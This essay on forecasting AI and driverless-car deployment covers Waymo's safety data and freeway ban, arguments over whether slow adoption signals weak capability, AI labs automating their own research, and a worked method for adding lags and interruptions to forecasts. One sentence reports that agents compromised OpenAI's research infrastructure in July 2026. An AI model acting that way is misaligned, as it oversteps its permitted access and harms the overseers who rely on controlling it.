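By 2025 driverless taxis worked in several cities, and forecasters had turned to how widely they would spread. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) projected that robotaxis would operate at large scale in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, but that only about 4% of new cars sold that year would be able to drive themselves without supervision. Waymo alone was operating in 15 American cities by November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The projected number of cities may already be too low, depending on what counts as large scale.

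Waymo's ridership shows why early growth is hard to extrapolate. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported somewhat over half a million weekly rides in November 2026, so the next doubling took about 19 months.

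Even half a million rides a week is a tiny part of city traffic. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024, by IIHS's count, and Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million by June 2026. The difference is about 220 million miles in eighteen months, or nearly 150 million a year. People in the four cities that IIHS studied drove about 55 billion miles a year, so Waymo's mileage is roughly 0.3% of that. Driverless cars were first deployed in a city in 2020, but it could still be decades before most urban taxi or car journeys are driverless.

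### How safe the cars are on city streets

In Waymo's own analysis of all 271.3 million miles, its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure is adjusted for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

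An independent analysis by IIHS also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. They had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Overall crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise or any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

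The injury figures probably make the cars look slightly safer than they are. Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its report on the IIHS study. It also noted that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the study period, while freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison also exclude freeways. Both analyses are good evidence that the technology is ready for city streets where Waymo operates, but neither shows that it is ready for freeways.

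### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. They hit nothing, and nobody was hurt. The next day, a Waymo car on another freeway tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

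Waymo had already tried to correct the problem. After its cars entered construction zones in May, it paused its freeway rides. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It resumed the rides later in the year. The department told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents happened despite these corrections and earlier restrictions.

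The closure on Route 101 affects all three constraints. It exposed a technical fault, because the cars still could not reliably recognise a closed road after a recall meant to fix this. Waymo lost its permission, with no end date. The closure will also cost Waymo money, because engineers have to find another fix and taxis that avoid freeways take longer on many journeys, so they can complete fewer paid rides a day.

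Unlike a government shutdown, the ban was a response to how the cars had behaved, so it was not simply political interference, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's response suggests that permission is not the only obstacle. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin to "evaluate our performance". It may have been protecting its reputation, or it may have thought that the fault could recur anywhere.

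Crash statistics were unlikely to reveal this fault, because three cars entering a closed road without hitting anyone add nothing to the count of injury crashes, even though workers on the road were in danger. When one person drives into a closure, the police can deal with that driver, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a fault in it can put the whole fleet at risk of the same mistake. It is therefore reasonable for a regulator to restrict the whole fleet after a few incidents, which means a company's deployment can stop much more suddenly than its crash rate would suggest.

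A forecaster should revise some of her dates and leave others nearly unchanged:

| Forecast | Revision after the ban | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's freeway service in California | later, by an unknown amount | permission and a technical fault |
| Waymo's freeway service in other states | later, but perhaps by less | a technical fault |
| When driverless cars can handle freeway construction reliably | somewhat later | the first fix did not work |
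| Waymo's service on city streets | little change | the fault has appeared mainly on freeways |

The department wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can work on the fault during the ban. If Waymo resumes freeway rides in Phoenix while California still forbids them, that will suggest the remaining delay in California is mostly due to the lack of permission. If it stays off freeways everywhere, that will suggest the software caused more of the delay.

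## Whether slow deployment should lengthen a capability forecast

Waymo's freeway ban followed a visible fault, so forecasters learned something about the cars from it. Most slow adoption of AI does not follow such an incident. A bank or ministry hasn't started to rely on a system that its developer says is ready, and a forecaster has to decide whether the delay is a reason to expect AI capabilities to improve more slowly.

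Slow deployment could be evidence for a longer capability forecast if organisations are holding back because the technology isn't good enough. It could also slow capability progress itself, if developers who sell less have less money and experience to build with. People who disagree about AI adoption mostly disagree about whether slow deployment is evidence that the technology isn't good enough.

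### Slow use as a sign of missing ability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks firms would use AI far more if it were better. The usual explanation for low use is that new technology takes time to spread through an economy. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called this "cope for missing capabilities". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that could learn on the job as a person does would spread quickly, because firms already know how to take on new workers.
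2. Outside programming, AI has not spread widely through firms or given them much value.
3. So today's AI can't learn on the job as a person does.

Patel singles out learning because he thinks people's jobs involve a hundred things a day that need judgement and context, and that vary by worker and by day. In his view, no fixed set of skills trained in advance would cover them. In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he denied that America's largest companies were holding back from AI because their managers were too stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his own podcast, where he needed no procurement approval, and still found it hard to get normal human-like work out of them.

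One blogger replied, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, that these limits exist only for people who don't use the tools fully, and that a hundred hours is too little practice. That may be right about some of the tools, but few managers need hundreds of hours of practice to get useful work from a new colleague. The reply therefore concedes, in effect, that those tools are harder to work with than a person.

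A better objection is to the first premise. A new doctor arrives with a licence and can be held responsible for mistakes, but a hospital that wants an AI to do the same work has to settle who is liable and get a regulator's approval. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists both among the reasons adoption might be slow however capable AI becomes. Patel could reply that most employers are less regulated than hospitals. A wholesaler or a design studio can subscribe to an AI service without a regulator's approval, so if it also makes little use of AI, regulation isn't the reason. His argument is therefore much stronger for lightly regulated firms than for ministries and hospitals, which are the best-known cases of slow deployment.

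Even where the argument works, low use suggests only that AI can't yet replace a whole employee, not that it can't do a single task such as checking a benefit claim. A forecaster should also push capability dates back only if use is lower than she expected. Most forecasters thought AI would help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it helped with 5.7%. By Patel's reasoning, that was a small reason to bring capability dates forward.

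Low use now is also a poor guide to how many years remain. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to an earlier essay by Patel, predicts that capability, diffusion or both will grow exponentially. If use starts at 1% and doubles every year, it reaches only 8% after three years but 64% after six. Patel expected human-level AI within a decade or two, so he was disputing only the shortest timelines.

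### Institutions that set their own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor explain slow use almost entirely differently. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that diffusion trails innovation by decades where mistakes are dangerous. Their view has this consequence for forecasters:

1. Organisations have to change how they work before they can depend on AI, and they change slowly.
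2. Better AI does little to speed up those changes.
3. So use would be slow whether AI was weak or strong, and slow use is poor evidence about what AI can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor have consistently distinguished slow deployment from slow progress in capabilities. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some took this as support for their thesis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned such readers in a heading that they might not have understood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that human and organisational change would limit the pace of social change "more than progress in capabilities". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

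The main objection is to the second premise. A sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems, and competition would push firms to let it. This seems plausible for some stages; for example, an AI that writes good code could connect itself to an old payments database. But in the invented schedule for the claims agency, eliminating the trial and the connection work still left 27 months of other work, such as budgeting and procurement.

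Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the remaining stages as fixed either. AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they think the next question is how to make the testing faster. So the second premise describes what happens if nobody changes the rules. A government could shorten the deployment lag by changing them, even if AI didn't improve.

Another worry is that forecasters can too easily blame institutions for slow deployment when the product is weak. They can check for this by looking at deployment in organisations where the institutional obstacles are small, most obviously the companies that build AI.

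### Research inside the companies that build AI

Those companies also matter because of what they use AI for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a feedback loop, with models that can program and do research helping to build better models, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. If he is right, outside adoption hardly matters to a capability forecast:

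1. An AI company can use its newest models in its own research without waiting for customers.
2. That use makes the research faster.
3. Faster research produces better models, which make research faster again.
4. So AI's abilities can rise quickly while most organisations are still writing their tenders.

This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of institutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a person can expect powerful AI soon without expecting the economy to change much until the 2040s or later.

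Kapoor and colleagues do doubt the second premise. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and most tests of AI's research ability use the checkable kind. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If people still have to do the open-ended part, it will delay the rest of the research. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) argued more generally that faster work on some scientific tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. In the scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT, just two activities, reading and writing, made up over half of the average scientist's use.

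A defender of the loop can reply that more of the work in AI research is checkable than in most sciences, since researchers can test whether a program runs and whether a model's score improves. People could keep choosing the questions while agents build and run the experiments. This would speed up research, but people's time and judgement would limit how much.

The third premise is uncertain even if the second is true. If each gain in research speed leads to another half as large, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to twice the first one (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If each leads to another at least as large, the total grows without limit. The argument's most dramatic conclusions require something close to the second case, but the first two premises are enough to conclude that outside adoption is fairly unimportant.

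### AI companies as adopters with few barriers

An AI company already owns its model, so it can use it without a procurement process. Its staff can program, and its rivals are trying to do the same work faster. It still has security rules and limited computing power, but it comes about as close as any large organisation to adopting AI as soon as AI is useful. The work these companies still can't hand over to AI is therefore worth a forecaster's attention.

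OpenAI's researchers adopted coding agents quickly. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher, ranked by use, used them only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and the research staff as a whole got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, the agents had done less work than the humans. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, though part of that rise may reflect a switch to more expensive models.

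OpenAI reported in November how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. These estimates come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The doubling in the first row has a larger effect if tasks come in sequence. Suppose a small project needs three such tasks in a row, and success on one doesn't affect the others. The chance that an agent finishes all three unaided rises eightfold, from about 1% (0.23³) to about 10% (0.46³), though it would still fail about 90% of the time.

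OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the table doesn't isolate a change in the agents' ability. The rise understates the improvement if researchers handed over harder work as the agents improved, but overstates it if they learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. The same company and mostly the same staff delegated both kinds of work, so institutional obstacles can't easily explain such a large difference.

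It is harder to tell how much faster the research itself became. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter read the charts in the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) as showing roughly eight times as much code per contributor but almost no recent growth in experiments per researcher. The commenter took this as evidence against a large speed-up from AI. It is some evidence, but agents could also help researchers choose better experiments, which would not show up in a count of experiments. OpenAI had named computing power as a limit on progress, and writing more code does not provide more chips for running experiments.

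The median researcher on the staff would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its people to keep the agents. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (100 ÷ 60). This estimate relies on a hypothetical answer from enthusiastic users, and programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The estimate also covers only labour, so research that is short of computing power would speed up by less.

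Google DeepMind also used AI heavily, but with a different result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, and found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capability had continued to rise at a steady rate.

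Suppose programming takes up a quarter of the time needed to develop a new model, and AI makes it five times as fast. Programming now takes 5% of the original time and everything else still takes 75%, so development takes 80% as long and progress is 1.25 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, progress would be only 1.33 times as fast. If the other work becomes harder, as it often does when researchers have used up the easy ideas, the trend could show no gain.

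Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This need not contradict the October finding, because AI can be a major factor in progress even if progress doesn't accelerate. If research became 20% less productive because the remaining problems were harder, and AI made it 25% more productive, progress would continue at the old rate (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). He may also have had newer work in mind, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October assessment deserves more weight on the question of speed, because an executive discussing recent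 launches has an obvious reason to praise his company's technology.

The OpenAI figures partly support Patel's argument. Researchers there had strong reasons to delegate and few people to stop them, yet agents failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Ability is clearly a constraint, and probably part of the reason other firms use AI less. But the figures don't show that the missing ability is learning on the job. The success rate also appears to have doubled in seven months, so a firm's decision not to use AI in the spring is poor evidence of what AI could do for it by the autumn.

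The contrast between OpenAI and other organisations supports Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI sells its models to anyone, although its staff get the newest ones first. Its researchers went from modest to heavy daily use in about eight months, while executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours a week. Some of that difference must come from the kind of work, as AI is especially good at programming, but the difference seems too large for AI's abilities alone to explain.

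OpenAI's experience supports the premise that AI companies can adopt AI quickly, but Google's casts doubt on whether adoption speeds up their work. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that it does. Forecasters can't yet say how strong this research loop is, but a ministry's slow procurement is no reason to think it weak, since the loop doesn't depend on the ministry.

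### How weak sales could slow development

The companies do need outside money, however, and slow deployment can most directly delay capability by reducing their revenue from customers, which leaves them less to spend on computing power. So far, spending has not depended closely on revenue. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Revenue covered a little under half of its costs on that measure. If sales had been a fifth lower, investors could have kept spending unchanged by covering a loss of $12.9 billion.

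Investors will do that only while they expect customers to arrive eventually, so funding can fall before revenue does if investors come to expect deployment later. Fortune reported a possible warning sign in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026): OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the industry, because customers may have moved to a competitor, whose spending on computing would then rise.

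Spending across the industry showed no sign of slowing. The chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns against reading too much into investment on this scale. The firms that spend the most also make the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly because they fear a rival will build powerful AI first. Their spending is therefore less reliable evidence that powerful AI is near, and it might continue through a period of disappointing adoption.

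How much a cut would delay a capability depends on how far off the capability is. Suppose a milestone requires a certain product of computing power and the efficiency of the methods, and each triples every year, so the product grows ninefold a year. Weak sales then slow the growth in computing power to 1.5-fold a year, but only after two years, because companies have already ordered the chips and begun the buildings. From then on the product grows 4.5-fold a year.

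| Milestone's date without the cut | Delay from the cut |
|---|---|
| 2 years away | none |
| 4 years away | 11 months |
| 8 years away | 2 years 9 months |

These growth rates are invented, and the true delays would probably be longer, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods. But the pattern should hold generally. Disappointing adoption is a better reason to lengthen a forecast for 2034 than one for 2028, and someone who expects human-level AI within two years can largely ignore slow adoption.

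It also matters who is slow to adopt AI. A benefits agency spends so little on AI compared with these sums that its delay doesn't affect anyone's data centre plans. Weak demand could even help research for a short time, since chips that aren't serving customers can run experiments.

### What developers learn from use

Developers also learn from customers. Rare faults show up sooner when more customers use a system, so a trial that takes one agency 30 weeks would take ten agencies three weeks. Some faults depend on conditions that a laboratory doesn't reproduce, as Waymo discovered with its closed freeways. Slow deployment can therefore delay feasibility itself when quality depends on messy real cases.

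This matters much less where developers can produce the hard cases themselves. They can check a mathematical proof or a program as well in the laboratory as at a customer's office, and AI companies use their own products heavily. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, a serious fault that was discovered without any deployment by a government ministry.

Outside use would become far more important if AI gained the learning ability that Patel says it lacks. He imagines billions of AI workers that can copy and merge everything they learn. Each job that one of them did would then improve all the copies, so a country that kept them out of its offices would deprive developers of training as well as sales. Patel expects this ability to develop gradually, taking another five to ten years from late 2025 to fully reach human level, so the link between use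 and capability may strengthen over that period. This is a reason to revisit the question later, but only a weak reason to lengthen a forecast now.

### Rules on building and rules on use

Governments can slow development even when sales are strong. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues gave data and energy shortages as examples of what might slow progress before 2030. A legal limit on data centres would slow development in the same way as an energy shortage, and would also leave less computing power for serving customers. A compulsory pause would stop development directly. Procurement rules, by contrast, change when an agency may buy a system but leave developers free to improve it.

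Export controls on chips restrict what developers in certain countries can buy, but the feasibility date depends on what a well-resourced developer anywhere could build. Controls that slow a company already behind the leaders will delay that company's products, and perhaps deployment in its home market, but will barely change the world's feasibility date. That date moves later if the controls reduce the leaders' supply of chips, or if the leaders had been learning from the company that was slowed.

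Restrictions can also shift effort from one project to another, as in a small case at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further security restrictions. The next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss.

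Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. So the restriction delayed one family of models much more than it reduced research. The figures cover only one week at one company, and researchers couldn't switch to other models under a pause that covered all of them. Still, whether a new rule justifies a longer forecast depends partly on whether it reduces the total effort or only redirects it.

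Some of the pressure for slower development now comes from inside the industry. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules. If either happened, it would be a much better reason to lengthen an all-things-considered capability forecast than delays in government IT projects are.

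### Which dates each delay should move

The entries below are for an all-things-considered forecast, and assume that the forecaster has just learned of the delay and knows its cause. (A compulsory pause moves neither date in a forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown.)

| Kind of delay | Date to move later | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agency misses its annual budget deadline | deployment | the software is unaffected, and the agency's spending is too small to matter to developers |
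| A new procurement rule adds a year of checks | deployment | developers can keep improving the system |
| Staff refuse a system that has passed an independent test in real use | deployment | the test has already answered the question about quality |
| A developer holds back a finished system that meets the standard | deployment | someone could already build it |
| A normally prompt firm drops a system because it fails on real cases | both | the failure is strong evidence about quality |
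| A regulator suspends a service after a repair fails | both | the developer has lost its permission, and the task is harder than it seemed |
| Customers across the economy buy much less than investors expected | both; feasibility mainly for distant dates | developers will be able to afford less computing power |
| A law limits data centres, or a compulsory pause stops development | both | developers can do less of the work |
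| Export controls slow a company that is behind the leaders | deployment, in the countries it serves | the leaders can still build the system |
| A security rule restricts one model while work on others continues | deployment of that model; feasibility only slightly | researchers move the computing power elsewhere |
| Research hits a setback on a system that the law bars from use until well after the new feasibility date | feasibility | the law was already the later constraint |
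| An agency takes exactly as long as the forecaster had allowed | neither | the forecast already included the delay |

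## How to build lags and interruptions into a forecast

A planner who must commit money now needs a forecast that allows for delays that haven't happened yet. The forecaster has to estimate how likely those delays are, how long they would last and what they would hold up. When a delay has already happened, the forecaster only has to decide which date it affects.

### The procedure

1. Fix the event and its conditions. Name the task, the required quality and cost, and the user. Say whether the forecast assumes that no war or deliberate slowdown occurs.
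2. Forecast the feasibility date, with a probability for each of several dates.
3. Estimate the deployment lag from a reference class of similar adoptions, including the unfinished ones.
4. List the interruptions that could change the dates. Give each one a probability, a length and the stage it would hit.
5. Ask which of these estimates tend to go together, such as late feasibility and long lags.
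6. Combine them by adding up the probabilities of all the routes that reach the event by a given date.
7. When news arrives, change only the estimate it concerns, then combine them again.

A forecaster can easily count the same interruption twice. Universal Credit's nine-year overrun includes a pandemic and several changes of policy, so a forecaster who uses projects like it as her reference class has already allowed for some interruptions. She should list an interruption separately only if she expects it to be more common or more severe now than it was in the past cases. She should also list events that would speed things up, as Operation Warp Speed did for vaccines.

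If the only dates are whole years, the sixth step is a sum over the possible feasibility dates *f*:

P(deployed by *t*) = Σ P(feasible in *f*) × P(lag is at most *t* − *f*, given *f*)

### A worked example

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster wants to know when a benefits agency will first rely on software that assesses disability claims, including the medical reports. She thinks the software will become feasible in 2028, 2030 or 2034, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. She expects a lag of 1, 4 or 10 years, again with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, and thinks the lag doesn't depend on the feasibility date. (All dates are ends of years.)

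| | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 4 years | Lag of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible in 2028 | 2029 (9%) | 2032 (12%) | 2038 (9%) |
| Feasible in 2030 | 2031 (12%) | 2034 (16%) | 2040 (12%) |
| Feasible in 2034 | 2035 (9%) | 2038 (12%) | 2044 (9%) |

The software has a 70% chance of being feasible by 2030. Four of the nine routes lead to deployment by 2034, with a combined probability of 49%.

She also sees a 20% chance that parliament will halt deployment for three years from the day the software becomes feasible. A halt would delay every route by three years, so only those that would otherwise have finished by 2031 could finish by 2034. Their probabilities add up to 21%. Her overall forecast for 2034 is therefore 0.8 × 49% + 0.2 × 21%, or about 43%.

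| Chance of deployment by 2034 | Before the news | Parliament imposes the halt | Parliament rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who allowed for the halt | 43% | 21% | 49% |
| Forecaster who ignored it | 49% | 21% | 49% |

If parliament imposes the halt, the forecaster who allowed for it cuts her forecast by 22 points, and the one who ignored it cuts hers by 28. If parliament rules out the halt, the first forecaster raises her forecast by 6 points and the second leaves hers unchanged. Both should keep the chance of feasibility by 2030 at 70% in either case, because developers can keep working regardless of what agencies are allowed to do.

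A halt to research delays feasibility. Suppose the government stops both research and deployment for the next three years, and research then resumes where it left off. The possible feasibility dates become 2031, 2033 and 2037, so the chance of feasibility by 2031 falls from 70% to 30%. The chance of deployment by 2034 is again 21%, because the ban on deployment ends before there is anything to deploy. A forecaster who added the two halts together would get a six-year delay and wrongly cut this chance to zero.

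The effect of a halt depends on its timing as well as its length. If parliament banned deployment from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031, the delay would be three years for software that became feasible in 2028, one year if it became feasible in 2030, and zero if it became feasible in 2034. The chance of deployment by 2034 would still be 21%, but the chance by 2035 would be 58%, the same as without a ban. If the halt instead started when the software became feasible, the chance by 2035 would be only 33%.

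News about the technology can change the estimate of feasibility, but it gives the forecaster no reason to change her estimate of the lag or of the halt. If the software isn't feasible by the end of 2028, she removes the first row of the table of routes and rescales the rest. The chance of feasibility by 2030 falls from 70% to 57%, and her forecast of deployment by 2034 falls from 43% to 35%.

### When late feasibility and long lags go together

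The lag often depends on the feasibility date. If medical reports turn out to be harder to interpret than developers hoped, that difficulty will delay the software and probably also lead agencies to test it for longer.

In the extreme case, a perfect match, software feasible in 2028 always has a one-year lag, software feasible in 2030 a four-year lag and software feasible in 2034 a ten-year lag. A partial match is more realistic, and the middle column below is halfway between independence and a perfect match. All three columns leave out the halt.

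| | Independent | Partial match | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed by 2029 | 9% | 20% | 30% |
| Deployed by 2034 | 49% | 60% | 70% |
| Deployed after 2040 | 9% | 20% | 30% |

The average deployment date is the middle of 2036 in every column, but very early and very late dates become more likely as the match gets closer. The chance of deployment by 2034 rises because the long lags now fall mostly on software that would have missed 2034 anyway. A planner who looked only at that date would think the dependence was good news and miss that the chance of waiting until after 2040 had doubled or tripled.

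The dependence also means that a missed date changes both her estimate of when the software will be feasible and her estimate of the lag. With a partial match, if the software isn't feasible by 2028, the chance of a ten-year lag rises from 30% to 36%.

Lags can also be shorter when feasibility comes late, because agencies have had longer to prepare and newer technologies have tended to spread faster. If the latest feasibility dates always came with the shortest lags, and the earliest with the longest, deployment would always fall between 2034 and 2038, with a 40% chance of it happening by 2034. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of dependence is stronger should calculate the forecast both ways.

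The chance of an interruption can also depend on when the technology becomes feasible, because rapid progress may alarm politicians. Suppose the chance of the halt is 40% if the software is feasible in 2028, 20% if in 2030 and zero if in 2034. The average is still 20%, but the forecast for 2034 drops from 43% to 41% because the halt now mostly affects the early routes. In this example, the dependence between feasibility and lag changes the forecast much more than the dependence between feasibility and interruptions.

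### Multiplying the chances of avoiding derailment

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to political interruptions to AI. It estimates the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The paper takes this to mean that AI is already deployed at scale by then, so the forecast covers both feasibility and deployment. It lists ten conditions, estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies those probabilities.

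| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI doesn't cause a delay itself, for example by advising people to slow down | 90% |
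| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The probabilities of the first five conditions multiply to about 1.1%, and those of the last five to 38%. Most of the pessimism comes from the technology estimates, which look much too low after three years in which AI has improved faster than most experts expected. The last five are still worth studying as a way to estimate how much interruptions lower the odds.

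Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay the event past the deadline at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war derails the event, and so a 70% chance that it doesn't. They relied partly on six superforecasters who estimated a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance over fifteen years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a war over Taiwan to cut off most of the world's advanced chips for years. Their 70% for regulation is not based on a similar calculation, and they called it a guess.

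Critics objected that the conditions are correlated, because better algorithms, lower running costs and more chip production would each make the others more likely. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose regulation and war each have a 30% chance of derailing progress. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 49%. It could be as high as 70% if the same international tension would cause both, or as low as 40% if each made the other less likely.

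Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their estimates were already conditional on a world on course for such AI. They had assumed that this world would build chip factories and power plants far faster than we do today, and would also face a higher risk of war and regulation. That answers the objection in principle, but people find it hard to imagine such a world consistently. One critic pointed out that if chip production had already grown massively, much less of it would depend on Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. Sanders accepted that their figure for a derailment over Taiwan might therefore be too high.

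Another complaint was that the model seemed to treat delay as failure, since a war or a depression makes AI harder to build but not impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the 30% is the chance of a war that delays the event past 2043, which most wars and recessions would not do. They thought that if the event happened by 2043, it would probably happen in the last five years, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. They advised readers who expect such AI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of derailment substantially. In their own forecast for 2100, the probabilities of the last five conditions multiply to 72%, and those of all the conditions multiply to 41%.

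The disability software shows that this reply is correct, but the method is awkward because the factor changes with the date. A halt would make 57% of the routes that would otherwise reach deployment by 2034 miss that date. With a 20% chance of a halt, the chance of derailment is 20% × 57%, or 11%. Multiplying the remaining 89% by the 49% chance of deployment without a halt gives the same 43% as before. For 2040, a halt would make only 36% of the successful routes miss the date, so the forecaster has to replace the 89% with 93%.

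| Chance of deployment by | No halt | Halt adds three years | Any halt counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 49% | 43% | 39% |
| 2040 | 91% | 84% | 73% |

Adding the delay to each date gives the right probability for every deadline. Multiplying probabilities by a factor instead requires a separate estimate for each deadline, and reusing the same factor for a later deadline makes the forecast too pessimistic.

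The list is also one-sided because it omits events that could bring the date forward. A critic suggested a race between countries, a surge of investment, and expensive early AI that makes key scientific discoveries. If each had a 5% chance of preventing a missed deadline, the overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders called it very reasonable to include such scenarios. The 5% figures are invented, and they would be too high if the deadline would otherwise usually be missed by decades. But when the starting estimate is so low, omitting even unlikely events that speed up progress can change the result more than including all five derailments does.

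### Lags in a model of AI takeoff

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treated lags differently. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. The definition therefore allows for the time needed to make the changes, but not for delays that arise because organisations have other priorities or need someone's permission.

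Davidson's model ignores any lag between developing and deploying AI. He ran it many times with different inputs, then adjusted the results by eye to allow for lags in training and deploying AI and for sudden jumps in progress.

| Years from 20% to 100% | Model | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Median | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th percentile | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 20 |

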